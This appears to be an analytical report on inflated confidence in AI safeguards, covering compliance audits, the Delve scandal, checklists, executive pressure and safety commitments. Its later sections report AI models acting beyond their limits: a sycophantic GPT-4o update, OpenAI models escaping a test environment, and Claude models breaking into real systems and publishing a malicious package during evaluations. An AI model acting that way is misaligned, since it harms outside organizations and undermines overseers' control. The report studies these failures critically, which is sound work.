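Private firms publish much less about what they ask vendors and how vendors answer. Surveys of hospitals and financial firms give some idea of what these buyers check, but not of how they chose their products.

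*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those used tools from outside developers, either instead of or in addition to tools from the company that supplied their patient record system. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that in 2024, 70.7% of hospitals that used machine learning with their patient records said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% the year before. Only 56.9% said they had done the same for bias, and 58.1% said they monitored models after introducing them. These figures are self-reported and don't distinguish a careful local trial from a quick look at the vendor's results.

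Buyers have strong reason to check a product's performance locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a model from Epic, a large supplier of patient record systems, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a common measure of how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The sepsis model scored 0.63 when outsiders tested it. A hospital that relied on the advertised figure could not have known that the model performed far worse than advertised.

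Financial firms often know that they don't fully understand the AI they have bought. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because some of it came from outside suppliers. Another 34% claimed complete understanding. Admitting partial understanding may make a firm more careful. Overconfidence is more likely among the firms that claimed complete understanding, but the survey didn't test what they knew.

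## What do certificates and compliance checklists prove?

Buyers often accept a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate instead of doing their own checks, although neither measures how an AI model behaves.

### What the documents cover

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls a service company uses to look after its customers' data. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, stresses that it is not a certification. A certification badge would wrongly imply that every company had passed the same examination. An examination can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (roughly, whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design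 of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to handle a type of risk. ISO 27001 covers information security. To be certified, a company lists its security risks, decides what to do about each, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It requires an AI policy, risk assessments and an assessment of how the company's systems might affect people, but it sets no minimum score for a model. For both standards, a certification body checks that the management system meets the requirements and returns every year.

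| What a buyer might ask | SOC 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate | ISO 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any employee switch off the filter? | Perhaps, if the examination covered access to that system | Shows only that the company manages access risks | Shows only that the company assigns responsibility for AI systems |
| Does the vendor test the filter before each release? | Only if the vendor listed this as a control | No | Shows that the vendor has some process for testing |
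| How many attacks get past the filter? | No | No | No |

A well-documented procedure can satisfy the auditor whatever its result, as in the audits Michael Power described. If a filter misses 30% of attacks in its pre-release test and a manager signs off anyway, the auditor can still correctly report that the control operated as described.

The audit still has value, because AI safeguards also depend on ordinary security. A filter is useless if any employee can disable it. When Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, buyers learned that it had a working system for managing AI risks, which some competitors may have lacked, but not how often jailbreaks work on Claude.

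The company being examined normally chooses and pays the examiner for all of these documents. The buyer relies on the result but doesn't pay for the examination and has no say in how thorough it is.

### The rush to get a report

A young company usually wants a SOC 2 report because a customer won't sign without one. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance firm Scytale advertised to startups on billboards and an LED truck, with the message that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, *While tech week talks AI*, 2026).

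Dozens of software vendors sell help with these reports, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The software can be useful because it lets an accountant pull evidence directly from a client's systems instead of collecting dozens of screenshots. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so they send their customers to firms that can. Some of those firms are small and sign a great many reports. Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, says any five reports from such a firm will be the same apart from the client's logo.

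These referrals add to the usual conflict of interest. An accountant who is hard on a client normally risks losing that client, but one who gets most of their clients through a software vendor could lose all the others too. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns of this dependence, and also of vendors that impose deadlines or sell the examination as part of a package at a price they set.

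The accountants who make these criticisms aren't neutral, because they charge more than the fast firms and lose business to them. Pawlicki also says that most companies hire credible firms and most accountants use the software properly, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. Even so, a buyer who asks only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report gives the vendor no reason to pay for a careful one.

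### The accusations against Delve

Delve sold software for getting through these examinations quickly. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, the startup accelerator Y Combinator backed it, and it soon reached a $300 million valuation.

In March 2026, a group of anonymous customers accused Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes a sales call on which the price of a SOC 2 report fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, once the customer threatened to go elsewhere. Delve's salespeople said the work would take only ten hours. According to the group, the software then offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. It also offered a public "trust page" listing security measures, which the customer could publish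 before doing any work.

The group based its main accusation on leaked reports. According to Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026), the group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, with the same paragraphs, grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions but different company names and logos. The group also alleged that drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

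Delve denied all this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it did not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and reached their own conclusions. It also said that similar wording was to be expected when companies adopt the same standard controls, and that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit.

Delve's second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, went further than the first in both apologizing for the service and attacking critics. Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. The company was offering free re-audits, dropping some audit firms and halting any automation involved in audits. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretenses, stolen data and used it for a smear campaign.

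By early April, Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and other customers had announced they were moving to rival platforms.

The allegations were unproven when Chio wrote about them on May 21, and no court appears to have ruled on them since. It is also unclear whether Delve is a defendant in any lawsuit. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says a class action filed in federal court in northern California on April 21 names Delve. The law firm Hausfeld filed a class action in that court on the same day, but its summary, *Mercor Data Breach*, describes claims against Mercor, an AI recruiting company, and does not mention Delve.

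Even if the count of 493 nearly identical reports is right, the shared wording alone proves little. Auditors' opinions on company accounts also read almost the same from one company to the next, and Delve is right that standard controls lead to standard descriptions. The shared mistakes and nonsense are harder to explain, because an auditor who had read the reports with any care would have removed them. They would be good evidence that nobody read the reports properly, and somewhat weaker evidence that nobody tested the controls. Delve's answer that independent auditors signed the reports is a weak defense, since the accusation is that those auditors signed whatever they received.

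DeepDelver says it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and that the trust page helped its company close deals. If so, Delve's customers had a fair idea that their paperwork didn't match their security, much like Meyer and Rowan's decoupled organizations. It was their own customers whose confidence was inflated. DeepDelver's members had doubts about whether the process would pass an audit, but they took the word of Delve's salespeople, who kept mentioning well-known clients, although those names were only reassuring if the clients had checked the process themselves.

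Almost everyone who has drawn lessons from the case sells something that would supposedly have prevented it. Chio runs a company that makes software for assessing vendors, and WeMoral sells software for whistleblowers. The AICPA took a more practical step in May 2026 when, without naming Delve, it told the accountants who review other firms' work that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a reviewer who sees signs of trouble may select several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This should work well, because copying between reports shows up only when a reviewer compares them. But Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new accounting firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after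 it enrolls. A firm that works quickly could sign a lot of reports in that time.

### Security incidents at Delve's customers

LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to many AI models. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the company had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve. On March 24, 2026, shortly after the accusations appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.

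*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner that ran while LiteLLM was building its software. LiteLLM had not restricted the scanner to a version it had checked. The scanner could read the long-lived passwords that LiteLLM used to publish new releases, and the attackers used that access to steal them.

Nothing suggests the certificates caused this. A thorough auditor might have objected to the stored passwords, but might equally have spent the time testing other controls.

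TechInformed reported that LiteLLM then said it would get recertified with help from independent auditors and Vanta, another compliance company. By September it had done so, and in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* it invited customers' security teams to use the new report in their vendor reviews. On October 21, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, LiteLLM (2026) reported. Nobody has called the new SOC 2 report fake, yet it did not prevent a second attack of the same general kind, which makes it harder to blame the quality of the audit. One company's experience can't show how much good audits reduce the risk on average, but it does show that a buyer could safely infer little from having the report on file.

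Context AI, another Delve customer, also had a security incident in 2026. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, and a few out of that many technology companies would probably have serious incidents in any year, whoever audited them. To show that Delve's customers were less secure, someone would have to compare their incident rate with that of similar companies that used other providers.

### Changing who pays the auditor

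The Delve case can't show how often auditors shade their findings to please the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides much better evidence from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, though the trial was about factories, not software.

Factories in Gujarat that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they made several changes:

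- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

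A clean audit was weak evidence that a factory complied. Out of 100 factories, 41 were within the limit, but auditors reported 93 as within it. Even if every factory they flagged really was over the limit, only 41 of the 93 clean readings, or 44%, were correct. Without an audit, the chance that a factory complied was 41%, so a clean reading should have raised it by three points at most. These real audits were about as uninformative as the invented certificate in the opening section, which raised the chance by four points.

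Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful under the new rules. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, and that honest reports can change how the audited companies behave. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. If the repeat measurements caused most of the effect, changing who pays for SOC 2 reports would achieve little unless somebody also checked the auditors. Checking them would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second engineer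 could measure the same chimney. Whether a company's controls are "suitably designed" is partly a matter of judgment, and two honest auditors might disagree.

### When a seal is a bad sign

A certificate can also be a reason to trust a company less. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with websites that didn't. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

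Dubious sites have more to gain from a seal, so they will be overrepresented among the holders if the issuer approves nearly everyone. Suppose sound and weak vendors are equally common, and the issuer approves every applicant. If 20% of the sound vendors and 40% of the weak ones apply, only one in three vendors with the seal is sound. A buyer who ignored the seal and picked a vendor at random would have a one in two chance of getting a sound one.

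Edelman's finding also held among complex commercial sites, so the explanation wasn't just that shops cause more trouble and buy more seals. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign. However, TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked largely at spam and downloads, so Edelman partly judged the seal on things it didn't cover. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety made the same mistake as a buyer who takes a SOC 2 report as evidence about a chatbot's behavior.

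This kind of selection is probably weak for SOC 2, because business customers demand the report from good and bad vendors alike. It could matter more for ISO 42001, which is newer and demanded by fewer buyers. The companies that get it early might be unusually careful, or might have an unusual need to reassure people. There doesn't seem to be any data to show which.

### Checklists in operating rooms

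A compliance checklist is often just a form that an auditor fills in. People can also use checklists while they work, and there is good evidence that this can save lives in surgery.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams went through it aloud before giving anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. They confirmed, for example, that they had the right patient and had given any antibiotics on time. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

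The study compared the same hospitals before and after introducing the checklist, with no control group, so other improvements could account for some of the change. The hospitals had also agreed to take part and had trained their staff. But practice changed along with outcomes. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%, which makes it more plausible that the checklist helped.

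Ontario told its hospitals to use surgical checklists and to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted a checklist. The hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations, yet the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

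The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of death of up to about 20%, which would be worthwhile, but not with the near halving that Haynes and colleagues saw. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, and many of their teams may already have been doing most of what the checklist required.

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested a simpler reason, that many teams had not really used the checklist. Ticking the box for antibiotics doesn't prevent infections if nobody gives them. Ontario had published hospitals' checklist completion records, so a hospital that ticked every box and changed nothing looked as good as one that had retrained its surgical teams.

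A later randomized trial suggests that the checklist itself was not the problem. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports on two Norwegian hospitals that trained staff and introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

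### Checklists for AI teams

No study of this quality exists for AI checklists. In the best-known research, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues asked 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies what would make a checklist useful, and worked with them to design one for treating different groups of users fairly.

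The practitioners said work on fairness usually depended on individuals who cared enough to push for it without much support. Raising a problem could delay a product and damage a career. Some thought a checklist would help, because an engineer takes less risk in asking an awkward question when the company's process requires someone to ask it. They also worried that teams would treat the list as a box-ticking exercise, especially if it reduced a difficult judgment to a yes or no. Madaio and colleagues concluded that a checklist should prompt discussion, fit into how a team already works and have the organization's backing.

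That advice is sensible, but it is based on what practitioners expected to happen. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came a little closer to observing practice in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* They asked 30 practitioners to develop a machine learning model and studied how software for measuring fairness affected their work. The software prompted some of them to think about harms they might have missed, but it could also narrow their attention to the harms it could measure. A team that relies on a safety checklist could similarly come to believe that anything not on the list is fine.

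The evidence that checklists change what AI researchers do is better when outsiders can see the result. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced a checklist on whether other people could reproduce a paper's results, and began encouraging researchers to submit their code. A researcher who ticked "code available" knew that any reader could look for it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half the year before to about three quarters. The new policy on code may have contributed more to the rise than the checklist, and sharing code was becoming more common anyway.

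Few items on an AI company's release checklist require evidence that the work was done. A busy engineer can tick "yes" beside "Tested the filter in every language the company sells it in" after testing only three. Somebody has to run the tests if the checklist requires results for each language and a named person can hold up the release when one is missing.

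## Does pressure from executives raise confidence above the evidence?

An engineer who can delay a release usually works for executives who want it to go ahead. Pressure from those executives could inflate confidence in several ways. Deadlines could leave too little time for testing, staff could tone down bad news before reporting it to executives, and companies could pay the people who approve launches in ways that reward approval.

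### Surveys of executives and staff

If pressure works this way, executives should trust their organization's AI controls more than the staff who run them do. Heimdal, which sells security software, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in May 2026, half American and half British. In the US, 29% of executives thought their organization had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of mid-level practitioners (Heimdal, 2026). In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. The survey was largely about employees leaking data through tools such as ChatGPT, and less about safeguards inside AI models.

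Even in the US, about seven in ten executives did not say the risk was under control, so most were hardly complacent. The executives and practitioners presumably worked for different companies in most cases, because Heimdal recruited individuals through Pollfish, an online survey platform, with quotas for country, role and seniority. Heimdal nevertheless described the gap between them as a divide "inside the same organizations". Heimdal also didn't screen for company size, and an executive at a 20-person firm may be able to oversee its use of AI personally.

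Heimdal calls both gaps statistically significant, but its figures are inconsistent. For the UK, it gives a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two ranks really agreed) below 0.001. Even if executives and practitioners had made up the whole British sample, a gap of 18% to 11% would give a p-value of about 0.03. The American p-value is 0.029. A gap of 29% to 7% would produce that value if each group had only about 30 people, and with groups that small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 41 percentage points. Heimdal may have tested the full range of answers instead of these percentages, but it doesn't give the group sizes needed to check.

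Heimdal concedes that its survey can't establish whether executives or staff are right. It still advises companies to plan around the staff's answer, and presents its own products as the remedy. Executives may know of protections their staff don't see, such as a contract that stops a vendor from keeping the company's data. Staff may be too pessimistic, or may hope that a gloomy answer will get them a bigger budget.

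Among British teams with full visibility into AI use, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. This fits the idea that people worry less when they see less of the evidence. But worried teams are also more likely to install monitoring, which could explain the gap.

Manifest Cyber, another security company, found a larger gap. According to Williams (2026), in *Manifest flags AI readiness gap between execs & AppSec*, 80% of executives and 40% of application security practitioners thought their organizations were prepared for AI-related supply chain threats. *Beyond the Black Box*, a summary of the same research, gives these as the percentages who thought their AI "posture" was mature. A company could be prepared for one kind of threat without having mature controls overall, so the result is hard to interpret without the exact question. Williams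 gives no sample size.

*The AI Confidence Paradox* (2026), a survey by the data governance software vendor AvePoint, compares confidence with incidents rather than comparing staff of different ranks. It covered 750 people responsible for data security, information management or AI programs. Of the organizations that were "very confident" they could prevent unauthorized access to data through AI, 72% had suffered such an incident in the past year, as had 62% of those that were "extremely confident".

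This is weaker evidence of serious overconfidence than it looks, because the incidents came before the survey and some organizations may have become confident by fixing the cause. AvePoint gives no incident rate for less confident organizations. The most confident group also had fewer incidents than the next most confident, so confidence may have been somewhat informative.

There doesn't seem to be an academic or official survey that asks executives and staff the same question about AI safeguards. AICPA & CIMA's *Executive insights on AI opportunities and risks* (2026) reports a survey of 1,735 executives but no other staff. It was run with North Carolina State University, which had less commercial interest in the results. A better study would ask an executive and an engineer at the same company how many of 100 test attacks a particular filter would stop, and then run the attacks.

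### When testers had doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved a sycophantic model update. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet the launch process included no test for it. The company launched the update because of the good test results and user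 feedback, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also uses those ratings to judge new models in user trials. A model trained to please users will probably do well in a trial that measures user satisfaction.

This case doesn't fit the theory that bad news fails to reach decision-makers, because the testers' doubts did reach them. The doubts may have been softened before they arrived, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this. The testers had been more concerned about tone and style, and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. It is still conjecture that AI companies have the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA.

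OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or pressure from executives in its account, though a company explaining an embarrassing mistake has some reason to leave those out. Its decision to launch might have been reasonable at the time. If testers feel uneasy about most updates and those updates usually turn out fine, a company can't stop every launch on a hunch. OpenAI doesn't report how often such hunches had been wrong.

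OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the measurements look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to publish known limitations with each update. The promise to act on testers' judgment would be the most useful if OpenAI keeps it, because a sycophancy test won't catch the next problem that nobody has thought to measure.

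### Less time for testing

The evidence that deadlines cut testing short is more direct. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report citing eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups got just days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be more cautious.

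Days and months aren't directly comparable, since automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. Testers can also start before a model is finished. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards. That gives them more time, but the version they test may differ from the one OpenAI releases.

Shorter testing inflates confidence only if people trust the results as much as they would trust those of longer testing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and testers would need 20 days on average to find it. Five days of testing would miss the flaw 78% of the time, so a clean result should lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 44%. Six months of testing would almost certainly have found it. After a clean result from either test, the company could truthfully announce that its testers had found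 no serious problems.

The testers who complained clearly understood how little a few days of testing could show. It is not known whether OpenAI's executives also understood this and accepted the risk, or thought the short tests were enough. So there is good evidence that competition shortened testing at one company in 2025, but no evidence that this made anyone there overconfident.

### Commitments that conflict with a launch

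In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes the broader accusation that when a company's commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". Gallagher wrote the piece for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants outsiders to set and check AI companies' safety standards.

Its most disputed example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level, in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. It said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so broken a new California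 law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex and that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

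Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI had little evidence for its confidence that the model lacked autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It had applied a more cautious standard to cybersecurity, treating the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Applying the same standard to autonomy would have triggered safeguards that OpenAI was still developing.

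We would expect this if the launch had influenced OpenAI's judgment, but there is an innocent explanation. The model had passed all of OpenAI's warning thresholds for cybersecurity, and the company had no equivalent thresholds for autonomy. OpenAI also disclosed that its evidence was weak, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do.

In July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its later models had escaped a test environment, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that at least one of them clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The escape shows how soon a judgment that a model lacks an ability can stop applying to its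 successors, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

Gallagher's case against xAI is simpler because the company set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time. That one score just under the limit proves little, but it is a reason to ask how many versions the company tried.

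In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put in place the safeguards a dangerous model needed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the requirement had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

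This is the most direct testimony that commercial pressure influences what AI companies conclude about their own models. It also complicates the case for strict commitments. If a company must stop work when it finds a dangerous ability, while its rivals continue, everyone involved has a reason to doubt the finding. A weaker commitment could make the danger easier to admit, but the company would then be less obliged to act on it.

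In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its rules for releasing models. It had previously refused to release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. If every developer adopted this last condition, the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them, though a developer that stops alone may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on.

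When a company openly weakens a promise, the people most likely to become overconfident are those who still rely on the old version, such as a buyer who approved a product because its developer had promised to pause. The company doesn't deceive anyone who reads the new version.

The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its examples can't show how often companies keep them. OpenAI has since provided counterexamples. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model had reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Both decisions were costly, but OpenAI made them after the July escape, when it was under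 intense public scrutiny, so they don't show what it would have done without that attention.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers' safety practices about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The edition's scores, shown below, are on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

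| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering gives reviewers more to give credit for, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators, though safer companies may also be more willing to answer questions. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

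The institute also has its own position. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which concerns policy rather than safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies whose models customers can download and fit with their own safeguards.

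The index is better evidence of what companies have promised, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The grades don't measure overconfidence, because the reviewers didn't compare companies' beliefs about their safeguards with how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic's C+ also doesn't show how well Claude resists jailbreaks.

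### Who can stop a launch?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and safeguards. OpenAI says the group advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group. The institute also found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without executives' agreement.

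An executive who can overrule safety advisers won't necessarily do so. Somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Advisers who could block any launch might be too cautious, since people would blame them for disasters but not for useful products that never appeared. OpenAI consulted the group on GPT-5.3-Codex, and its members agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much influence safety staff have. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

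The claim that people approve unsafe launches because of how companies pay them is mostly conjecture. Executives have commercial reasons to launch, and Karnofsky's account shows that these can put pressure on safety judgments. But there seems to be no public evidence on whether the people who approve launches earn more when a model ships on time, or whether those with more to gain approve more often. An AI company could run a small version of the Gujarat audit trial by paying some safety reviewers bonuses for accurately predicting how models behave after release, and comparing their judgments with those of reviewers whose bonuses depend on the company's results.

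## What have incidents revealed about safeguards that were trusted?

An incident can show whether a company's confidence in a safeguard was justified. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of AI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems or weakened the controls on them. Most of these incidents happened during the companies' own training and testing, often without the safeguards that customers get. They are therefore good evidence about how well the companies isolated and monitored their models, but weak evidence about the filters in commercial products.

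### A connection that Anthropic thought was closed

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how good it is at cyberattacks. In one kind of test, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the test machines did have a live internet connection in some tests it ran with Irregular, an outside firm. This happened after a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection.

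Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one.

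Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Both companies apparently believed the connection was closed without checking carefully, which is inflated confidence even though nobody was trying to sell anything. The models then got the same mistaken information from their prompt. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation.

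The two safeguards, isolation and the model's own training, did not fail independently. Suppose isolation fails in 1 test in 100, and a model that can reach a real system normally attacks it 1 time in 100. If these failures were independent, an attack would happen in 1 test in 10,000. But if a model that has been told it is in a simulation attacks half the time, the rate is 1 in 200. In this example, a company that treated isolation and training as independent layers of protection would underestimate the rate of attacks by a factor of 50.

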